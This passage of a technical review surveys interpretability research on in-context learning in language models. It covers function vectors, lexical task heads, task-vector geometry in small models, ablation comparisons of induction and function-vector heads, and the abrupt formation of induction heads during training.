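An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" specifies a task without any examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the causal search for function-vector heads to such prompts. They had a large model write instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each.

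The original search uses prompts with scrambled examples, which do not reveal the task, and an instruction has no obvious equivalent. Davidson and colleagues used three substitutes: meaningless strings of tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, ordinary passages of text, and instructions for other tasks. They averaged the results and selected 20 heads per model.

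In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt without instructions or examples raised average accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. But most of the heads differed from those the same search found with examples. Only 7 of the 20 matched in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of the 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction tuning.

The researchers also built mixed vectors by taking the heads found with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other kind. Accuracy generally fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than in the reverse case. The heads found with instructions therefore also carry some task information when the model sees examples, while the heads found with examples are less useful when it sees instructions.

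Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they contain different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger signal.

Several base models, which have had no training in following instructions, produce weak instruction vectors. In three of them, a vector taken from the instruction-tuned version of the same model worked nearly as well as it did in that version. These three base models evidently already contain the later components that carry out the task, but lack a good way to turn an instruction into a suitable vector.

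Davidson and colleagues conclude that function vectors do not provide a common representation of a task across instructions and examples, but they acknowledge that one could exist elsewhere in the model.

### Lexical task heads

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate by decoding each head's output with the logit lens and looking for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries with their capitals. When the prompt asks which company makes a product, the same head's output decodes to "companies".

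The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a task and prompting style if its ten highest-ranked tokens include a word naming the task, taken from a prepared list, on at least 10 percent of the prompts. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical heads qualified with both instructions and examples. The threshold is lenient, since a head can qualify in both styles even if such words appear on only 10 percent of the prompts in each.

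The patching results are stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, multiplied them by a constant and patched them into prompts with no information about the task, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though some of the heads were the same. Lexical heads recovered 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

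This is compatible with the results on function vectors, because the two studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues patched one head at a time and ranked heads by their average effect over many tasks, so a head that matters only for capital cities would rank low. Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, then patched them as a group and amplified their outputs. They also ran the usual search for function-vector heads, and the top 20 it found were largely different from the lexical heads.

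A model can therefore have some heads whose role depends on how the prompt presents the task and others that identify the task either way. Neither group is the whole mechanism, and on tasks where lexical heads recover only 10 percent of performance, other components must supply most of the information. Unlike the heads behind concept vectors, lexical heads can introduce a task into a prompt with no examples when their outputs are amplified.

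Lexical heads help explain why a model's accuracy depends on the wording of a prompt. Their outputs are generally stronger on prompts that the model answers correctly, and amplifying them corrects some of its failures. In one failure, the model completes the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of the car's producer, Dodge. The middle pair is ambiguous, since North Korea could be read as either a producer or a country. With ambiguous pairs like this, the heads that name the producer task became weaker and those that name the country task became stronger.

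The same approach has some effect beyond single-word answers. On JavaScript coding problems, moderately amplifying the heads that decode to "Python" made the model switch to Python 90 percent of the time. Amplifying them further made it repeat the word "Python". All these tasks have a short name, so it is unclear whether lexical heads also represent tasks that no single word describes.

### Stored tasks and new tasks

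Producing antonyms and naming capital cities are tasks a model has already learned in training, so a vector might only have to select one. Testing whether a vector can also specify a new task is hard in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training text contained. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on known sets of tasks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies two-layer models trained on a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A model trained on few chains memorizes their tables and uses the sequence to identify which chain produced it.

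It does this with what the researchers call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The head, in the second layer, spreads its attention widely and averages these vectors:

φ = (1 / n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state at position i and n is the number of pairs. The average φ is a task vector, which the last MLP block combines with the current state to predict the next state.

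The code λ must represent the pair of states as a unit. Suppose one chain always cycles through A, B and C, and another through A, C and B. All three states are equally common in both chains, so if λ were only the sum of one vector for the first state and another for the second, its average would be the same for both. A separate code for "A, then B" distinguishes the chains because that pair occurs only in the first.

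Replacing φ with the task vector from a different chain made the model predict according to that chain, even though the input sequence came from the original one. The vector passes the transfer test, but only among chains the model has memorized. At this stage, the model does not generalize to new chains.

Models trained on more than about 94 chains instead develop an induction head, which attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and reproduces their frequencies. This works on new chains and doesn't need a vector that identifies the chain. With further training, these models switch to memorizing their training chains, unless there are more than an estimated 7,000 chains.

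Selecting a stored task and learning a new one therefore rely on different circuits in these models, though not in every possible model. Gibson and colleagues also showed that a simplified version of the task-recognition circuit can predict unseen chains under certain conditions, so an averaged vector can in principle describe a new task.

#### Mixtures of task vectors

When the context is too short to identify a task, a model can combine several stored ones. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small models trained on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. They defined the vector θₖ of task k as the average hidden state on long sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, they could approximate the hidden state h as

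h ≈ μ + Σ βₖ θₖ + ν

where μ is the overall average and ν represents the current token. The weights βₖ are at least zero and sum to 1. They closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far, as calculated with Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose a model has learned three dice that show a six with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and that all three are equally likely at the start. After one six, the probabilities of the dice are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, so the weights should be about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. After a second six, the ratio is 36 : 4 : 1 and the weights are about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02.

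To test whether the model uses these weights, the researchers replaced them with random ones. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new mixture. For dice, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.03, compared with 0.11 without the intervention.

A mixture of stored dice cannot represent every new die. In the example, no mixture gives a six a probability above 1/2, so the model would need another way to represent a die that almost always shows a six. Yan and colleagues found that models trained on many different tasks handle new tasks using directions in the residual stream that are nearly orthogonal to the main task vectors. These directions encode statistics of the sequence itself, which for dice means how often each number has come up.

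The researchers tested the two sets of directions by suppressing each in turn. The table shows how much of the model's benefit from context each suppression removed. The three familiar tasks made up 90 percent of the training data.

| Training data | Task-vector directions: familiar tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Other directions: familiar tasks | Other directions: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
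| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Values above 100 percent mean the model did worse than it would without any context. The researchers searched for the other directions by optimizing their effect on less common tasks, so a large effect on new tasks is not surprising. The small effect on familiar tasks is more informative, because the search did not guarantee it.

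The evidence from large models is weaker. Yan and colleagues took word tasks such as antonyms and altered the input word or the answer to make unnatural variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state approached the right task vector as ordinary examples accumulated, but stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors on the unnatural variants. They report the same pattern across 12 pretrained models, with Gemma-3-4B as an exception. However, a few task vectors span only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so most unrelated states would also be nearly orthogonal to them. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models, so it is unknown whether the states on unnatural tasks could also work as task vectors.

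Other small models form vectors for new tasks, but these vectors carry limited information. Dong and colleagues trained transformers without softmax on linear regression problems in which each prompt has its own random weights. A task vector from one prompt worked about as well as a single solved example. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that standard transformers trained from scratch on linear regression also form task vectors, but these vectors are noisy.

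For some tasks, the model does not form a fixed vector. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, scattered in order among random tokens. To predict the next bracket, the model tracked the entire sequence of brackets so far. That sequence explained about 97 percent of the variation in the model's hidden states, while the number of brackets still open explained only 16 to 42 percent. Unlike with dice and Markov chains, the hidden state therefore never settled into a stable summary of the task.

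### Mappings that run both ways

A single vector can also fail on a task whose parts the model already knows. In the theory of Dong and colleagues, a task vector acts as one blended example, and the prediction is linear in the query and always lies along the example's output, y*. If the task is to swap the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a", the vectors for both letters must lie along y*, so the vector for "A" is some number c times the vector for "a". Applying the rule twice multiplies the vector for "a" by c² and must return the original, so c can only be 1 or −1, which means the two vectors must be identical or opposite.

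If c is 1, input and output are identical, as in copying. If c is −1, they are exact opposites, which might roughly describe antonyms. The theory predicts that a vector will fail on every other mapping that runs in both directions. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B, using vectors from ten-example prompts.

| Mapping | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions | Examples, both directions |
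|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The function vector's failure is clearest when the task is to swap a letter between upper and lower case. The model always did this correctly when the prompt included examples. With the vector alone, it gave the right letter but was close to chance on whether to capitalise it. On the other two-way mappings, the model made more errors than on letters even with examples, so part of the difficulty is in the task itself.

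Another possible explanation does not depend on the algebra. The vector comes from a prompt that ends in a particular query. If that query is a lower-case letter, the saved state may represent "give the capital" instead of "swap the case". Such a vector would be right about half the time when applied to a random letter.

If one vector holds too little information, several might do better. In prompts with examples, Dong and colleagues replaced the hidden state at every arrow instead of only at the last one. In Llama-13B, this raised accuracy on two-way mappings by only about 1 to 2 percentage points over a single vector. With four examples, accuracy was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several.

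### Negation in sentences

Tasks on single words also leave out much of what language requires, such as identifying which part of a sentence a word affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope, the part it negates, is "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests whether vectors can make GPT-J and Qwen3-4B identify both in sentences from online reviews. It counts only sentences that the model handles correctly when given ten examples.

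Function vectors and task vectors reached up to about 90 percent accuracy in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen at finding the negation word, but between 0 and 50 percent at finding its scope, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format. Answer length cannot fully explain the lower accuracy, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the model had to give only the last word of the scope.

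Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope. The researchers suggest this may be because replacing the hidden state also overwrites the results of earlier computations, which adding a vector cannot do. Finding the negation word is also limited evidence that the models understand negation. Before the researchers excluded sentences the models got wrong, GPT-J and Qwen found the word in 62.0 and 64.3 percent of cases with ten examples, compared with 64.7 percent for a simple baseline.

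## Which heads few-shot performance depends on

Adding a function vector to a prompt can make a model perform a task, but this does not show that the model needs the heads the vector comes from when the prompt contains examples. To test whether it does, researchers remove heads and measure how far accuracy falls. Some of these experiments suggest that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, and others suggest that function-vector heads are.

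### The case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their clearest ablation evidence came from small attention-only models, and they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on later tokens than on earlier ones, not by few-shot accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, on few-shot prompts. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1 or 3 percent, which in Llama is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

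Their main tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In the repetition task, the label is "Foo" for a sequence such as "X H X H" and "Bar" for random letters. The recursion task uses sequences such as "V D D D", and the centre-embedding task uses sequences such as "X B V B X". In a fourth task, a fruit followed by an animal is labelled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is labelled "Bar". The table shows Llama's accuracy with ten examples. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

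| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing about ten induction heads lowered accuracy on repetition by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for random heads. The pattern was the same in InternLM2-20B, but the drop was smaller, at 14.7 points.

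Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains on ordinary language tasks from seeing ten examples rather than none. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1 percent of induction heads cut Llama's gain by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On film-review sentiment, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113 percent, so the model then did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, removing induction heads was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

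In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. At the final colon of a prompt, for example, a head could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. Blocking this attention in the top 1 percent of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on repetition to 65.3 percent, almost as much as removing the heads did. They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. However, function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would disable any of them that were in that 1 percent.

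Smaller models also depend on heads with high induction scores. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. Average accuracy on 19 simple tasks fell by 22.6, 14.6 and 19.5 percent of its original value. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by about 4 percent in the two larger models but raised it by 17 percent in the smallest, so the results for that model are noisy.

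Sabry and Belz also trained versions of each model on text that included random sequences repeated once. At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in the ordinary models, but removing them reduced performance less, by 4.9 percent in the smallest model and 10.3 percent in the middle one. They suggest that the extra training on copying produced several heads that can substitute for one another. A head's high induction score therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

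### Ablation with exclusion

None of these experiments separated induction heads from function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did so in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a prefix-matching score and a function-vector score, which is its average effect in Todd and colleagues' causal search. They calculated the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt.

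Ranking heads by prefix matching and by function-vector score puts mostly different heads at the top. The top 2 percent on each score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the top 5 to 10 percent for prefix matching, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training.

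Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads, starting with the highest-scoring heads on each measure. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two types converged. The correlation between the two scores can explain this, because removing the top 10 percent of heads by prefix-matching score also removes many of the best function-vector heads.

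They then repeated the experiment using ablation with exclusion, which removes the top-ranked heads of one type but spares any that rank in the top 2 percent for the other. Suppose a researcher wants to remove 50 induction heads from a model with 1,024 heads. The top 2 percent for function vectors is about 20 heads. The researcher goes down the induction ranking, skipping any of those 20, until 50 heads have been removed.

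With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters had about the same effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds of heads had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap grew with model size. The main result also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or the outputs of other heads instead of averages.

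This is good evidence that large models can do without heads that perform only induction, at least on these tasks. The contribution of heads that score high on both measures is less clear. Removing induction heads with exclusion leaves these heads in place, so any induction they perform remains in the model. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier effects of removing induction heads mostly to the heads that score high on both measures, but the experiment does not show which of their two functions few-shot performance depends on.

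The comparison also favours function-vector heads because researchers select them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, whereas they select induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents the simplest form of circularity, but most of the tasks are still similar. Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns are quite different, and their ablations did not use exclusion, so their results are compatible with a larger role for induction on such patterns.

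### How the measure reverses the result

The relative importance of the two types of heads reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads with low function-vector scores reduced the benefit of later context more than removing function-vector heads did. This gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either type had no noticeably greater effect than removing random heads.

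Token-loss difference can also improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most non-induction heads increased their measure of in-context learning. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either ordinary language patterns or earlier context. If an ablation damages the model's ability to use ordinary patterns, context can partly compensate, but only once there is enough of it.

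Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. If an ablation raises these to 3.5 and 2.9, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference between them grows from 0.4 to 0.6. A change in token-loss difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the two losses.

A training experiment shows why induction heads affect this measure so much. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. The first model was trained to predict every token. The second model's loss excluded any token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens, since an induction head could have predicted it. These tokens made up 31.7 percent of the text and remained in the second model's input.

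The modified model was much worse at copying. Its accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, it succeeded 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent for the ordinary model. Its token-loss difference also worsened during training. But the two models did not differ significantly on this measure when it included only tokens that copying could not predict. Token-loss difference on ordinary text therefore mainly reflects copying.

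The modified model did almost as well as the ordinary one on few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the query, such as naming a country's capital. Across 34 such tasks with five examples, it averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 percent. Function-vector heads still developed in the modified model, and its answers on these tasks depended on them. Both models are weak, so stronger copying might help more on tasks that neither could do.

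Even on these tasks, the ordinary model sometimes relied on copying, because an earlier example may have the same answer as the query. When Şahin and colleagues left out such examples, the ordinary model's average fell to 15.1 percent, while the modified model's rose to 22.1 percent. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent. This test is somewhat unfair because the prompt never shows the correct label, but the drop indicates that the model had mostly been outputting labels from the prompt.

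### Finding the labels and choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) propose that induction heads help a model identify the possible answers rather than choose the right one. They divide classification into task recognition, where the model works out the set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning, where it works out which label goes with which input.

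They score each head on each part by its effect on the logits of the label words. A head that raises the logits of both "positive" and "negative" by 3 helps with recognition but not with choosing between them. If "positive" is the correct label, a head that raises its logit by 1 and lowers the logit of "negative" by 1 helps with choosing. The researchers tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and report their main results for Llama3-8B on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt.

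Removing the top 3 percent of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Removing the top 3 percent of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percent, but the model still mostly answered with valid labels. Removing induction heads had an effect very similar to removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped considerably. On average, the top 10 percent of induction heads ranked around the top 20 percent for recognition but only around the middle for learning.

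This could explain why removing induction heads hurts performance on some classification tasks so badly, since a model that doesn't produce a valid label cannot be right. It does not explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so their models always gave a valid one. The fall to near 50 percent must have come from choosing the wrong label, which Yang and colleagues would attribute to a failure of task learning. Induction heads, or other heads with similar attention patterns, therefore seem to help models choose the correct label in tasks with abstract patterns.

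### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of heads also depends on how a model reaches its depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models based on the same 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design. The baseline had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model began with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated its middle four, training each copy independently, until it had 36. The looped model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice, for 36 steps in total. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

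The researchers followed Yin and Steinhardt's method, including its exclusion step, and removed 1 to 20 percent of heads. In the looped model, they counted each use of a head separately. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. The earlier result therefore holds for these designs too.

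The grown and looped models nevertheless depended more on induction heads than the baseline did. Removing larger shares of these heads reduced both few-shot performance and token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models. The difference also appeared at individual positions when 9 percent of heads were removed. The harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the first part of the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the baseline.

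Duplication offers a partial explanation. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers that were already strong before the first duplication. Higher induction scores cannot explain the looped model's greater dependence, because its strongest heads had about the same average prefix-matching score as the baseline's. As in Sabry and Belz's experiment, the scores did not reliably indicate what the model's performance depended on.

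The two models that made greater use of context also solved more school mathematics problems than the baseline at every number of examples tested, although the baseline nearly caught up with the looped model at eight examples. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

### Heads that suppress the correct answer

Ablating a group of heads shows their combined contribution, but heads in the same group can have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for this in three Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then an unlabelled pair. The rule is either a comparison, such as whether the pair's sum is greater than 7, or a test of whether the sum is divisible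 by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang measured how strongly the model favours the correct label over the other:

R = log P(correct label) − log P(other label)

Wang compared prompts that had the same query but examples of different rules, and measured whether each head's direct contribution moved R towards the answer for the right rule or away from it. Heads that moved R far enough towards that answer counted as supporting heads, which Wang calls writers, and heads that moved it far enough away counted as suppressing heads, or cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 supporting and 27 suppressing roles, with some heads counted in both families.

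Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts per combination. The middle columns show the average change in R, in nats.

| Model and rules | Supporting heads removed | Suppressing heads removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, suppressing heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| 1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
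| 1.4B, comparison | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing suppressing heads raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing supporting and suppressing heads together can make it look as if neither has an effect. In the smallest model (first row), removing the supporting heads lowered R by 0.25 and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, but removing both left it unchanged.

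The cancellation depends partly on the ablation method. When Wang replaced the same heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros (mean ablation), removing both groups lowered R by 0.17. Mean ablation also made the accuracy results less consistent. Removing the suppressing heads changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, and removing the supporting heads raised accuracy on the divisibility rules even though it lowered R.

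Accuracy and average R can move in opposite directions because accuracy depends only on which label is ahead. If R rises from −0.1 to +0.1 on nine prompts and falls from 5 to 1 on a tenth, the model gets nine more answers right, but average R falls by 0.22. Something similar happened in the smallest model on the divisibility rules, where removing both groups lowered R by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points.

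Some of the gain in accuracy could reflect a shift towards the more common label instead of better use of the examples. The intact models scored barely above 50 percent. If all rules and number pairs are equally likely, always choosing the label for "condition not met" would score about 61 percent on the comparison rules and 71 percent on the divisibility rules.

A fixed preference for one label does not fully explain what the suppressing heads do. For the strongest suppressing head in each of the six cases, Wang kept the attention weights but shuffled which token's content each weight applied to. This removed 52 to 83 percent of the head's negative contribution, so most of the suppression depended on the content of the prompt.

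#### Heads that change role

Some heads that suppress the correct answer in one task support it in another. Wang removed the heads that suppress the correct answer when the 410-million-parameter model applies comparison rules, and tested the model on antonyms. The logit of the correct antonym fell by 1.56, so the heads had been supporting it. Removing the same heads while the model named capital cities raised the logit of the correct answer, as it had on the comparison rules.

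Individual heads can also differ from their group. The model's strongest suppressing head for both kinds of number rules slightly supported correct antonyms and had no clear effect on capitals. So "supporting" and "suppressing" describe what a head does in a particular task, and a head that is active in many tasks does not necessarily help in all of them.

Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect can mix supporting heads with suppressing ones. On the comparison rules, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. On the divisibility rules, they included 1 of the 13 suppressing heads and 16 of the 27 supporting heads.

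Wang selected heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, not by the standard search for function-vector heads. That search favours heads that raise the probability of the correct answer, so it may miss many of the suppressing heads. The extent of overlap between the two selections is unknown.

Cancellation could also affect comparisons that involve induction heads. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 2 of the 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. If a group includes both heads that raise this probability and heads that lower it, and removing the group has no more effect than removing random heads, the heads may contribute little or their contributions may cancel out. Yin and Steinhardt's experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would require removing the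 supporting and suppressing induction heads separately.

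## How the mechanisms form during training

In a finished model, few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. Induction heads could still matter earlier in training if function-vector heads develop out of them. Researchers study this by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, and by changing the training data to see which mechanisms still appear.

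### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear suddenly. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for a large model. Token-loss difference rose to about 0.4 nats in the same window and then stayed there. Before the window, predictions stopped improving after roughly the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they kept improving as the text went on.

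The change is visible in the training loss, which normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The curve departs from that shape only in this window, where it has a bump. The loss averages over so many tokens that even a new ability such as arithmetic would hardly affect it, so a visible bump means that predictions changed across much of the text. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their loss curves have no bump. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

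Predictions for individual tokens changed as one would expect from induction. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing phrases that had occurred before, but worse at predicting the next token when a familiar token was followed by a new one. For example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" the first two times "Mrs" occurs, and after the phase change the model gave "Potter" a lower probability when "Mrs Potter" first appeared.

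All of this evidence is correlational, so another mechanism that formed in the same window could have caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings that could explain the timing. They saw the same pattern in small models trained on a different dataset, but all their other models read the same tokens in the same order.

Mixing the keys of neighbouring positions, which let one-layer models learn from context, also made models with two or more layers develop in-context learning earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning, because if they were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have stayed at its original time. But mixed keys could also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token, and the effect was smaller in larger models.

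Only the ablations directly tested whether in-context learning depends on induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues ran them only on small models. They therefore describe their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. They also consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over later while the token-loss difference remains at 0.4 nats.

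### Why formation is abrupt

An induction circuit has several parts that do little good alone. A record of the previous token doesn't help with copying until a later head matches against it, and the match doesn't help until the model outputs the token found. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. If the circuit's benefit is the product of three strengths, a · b · c, the gradient for a is b · c. This gradient grows 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, as all three strengths rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Progress is therefore slow until all the parts exist in a weak form, and then it accelerates.

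*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied these interactions by clamping, or fixing, the activations of parts of the circuit during training to see how the phase change responds. Muşat and colleagues later worked out the process mathematically for a simplified version of their two-layer model, with N item-label pairs in the prompt.

If the vectors have length D, this model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways for any D. The proof relies on symmetry. The items, labels and positions are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all the vectors of one kind leaves the data statistically unchanged. The average gradient must therefore also stay the same under rotation. It can change how strongly the model matches or copies a whole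 type of vector, but it cannot favour particular items or labels.

Only three of the 19 parameters became large, and together they form an induction circuit:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β sets how strongly the final item attends to a label that has retrieved the same item.
- γ sets how strongly the output layer uses the label found by the second layer.

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed slightly faster than before, so it did not need any of the other 16 as temporary support.

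The parts form in the reverse of the order the model uses them. At the start, each layer spreads its attention evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. This average contains a little of the correct label, in proportion to 1/N, so outputting the average is better than outputting nothing. The output parameter γ therefore grows first, in a time proportional to N.

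The matching parameter β grows next because uniform attention already leaves a useful trace of each item. The third label is the sixth token, so it gives 1/6 of its attention to the third item. The fourth label is the eighth token, so it gives the third item only 1/8. Each item therefore leaves its strongest trace at its own label, and the second layer can begin to match against that trace. The signal is weak, with a gradient proportional to 1/N², so β takes time proportional to N² to grow. Once β and γ have grown, attending to the right item immediately reduces the loss, and α grows quickly.

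In a long context, doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that only the three parameters can change, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. It also assumes that training uses the exact average gradient over all possible data rather than a sample.

Language models might form previous-token heads before induction heads, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues tested what happens when the information from such heads is already available. They patched the output of an early layer from a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also ranked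 among the top five at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that chance differences in the starting weights help determine which heads become induction heads.

### What predicts the timing

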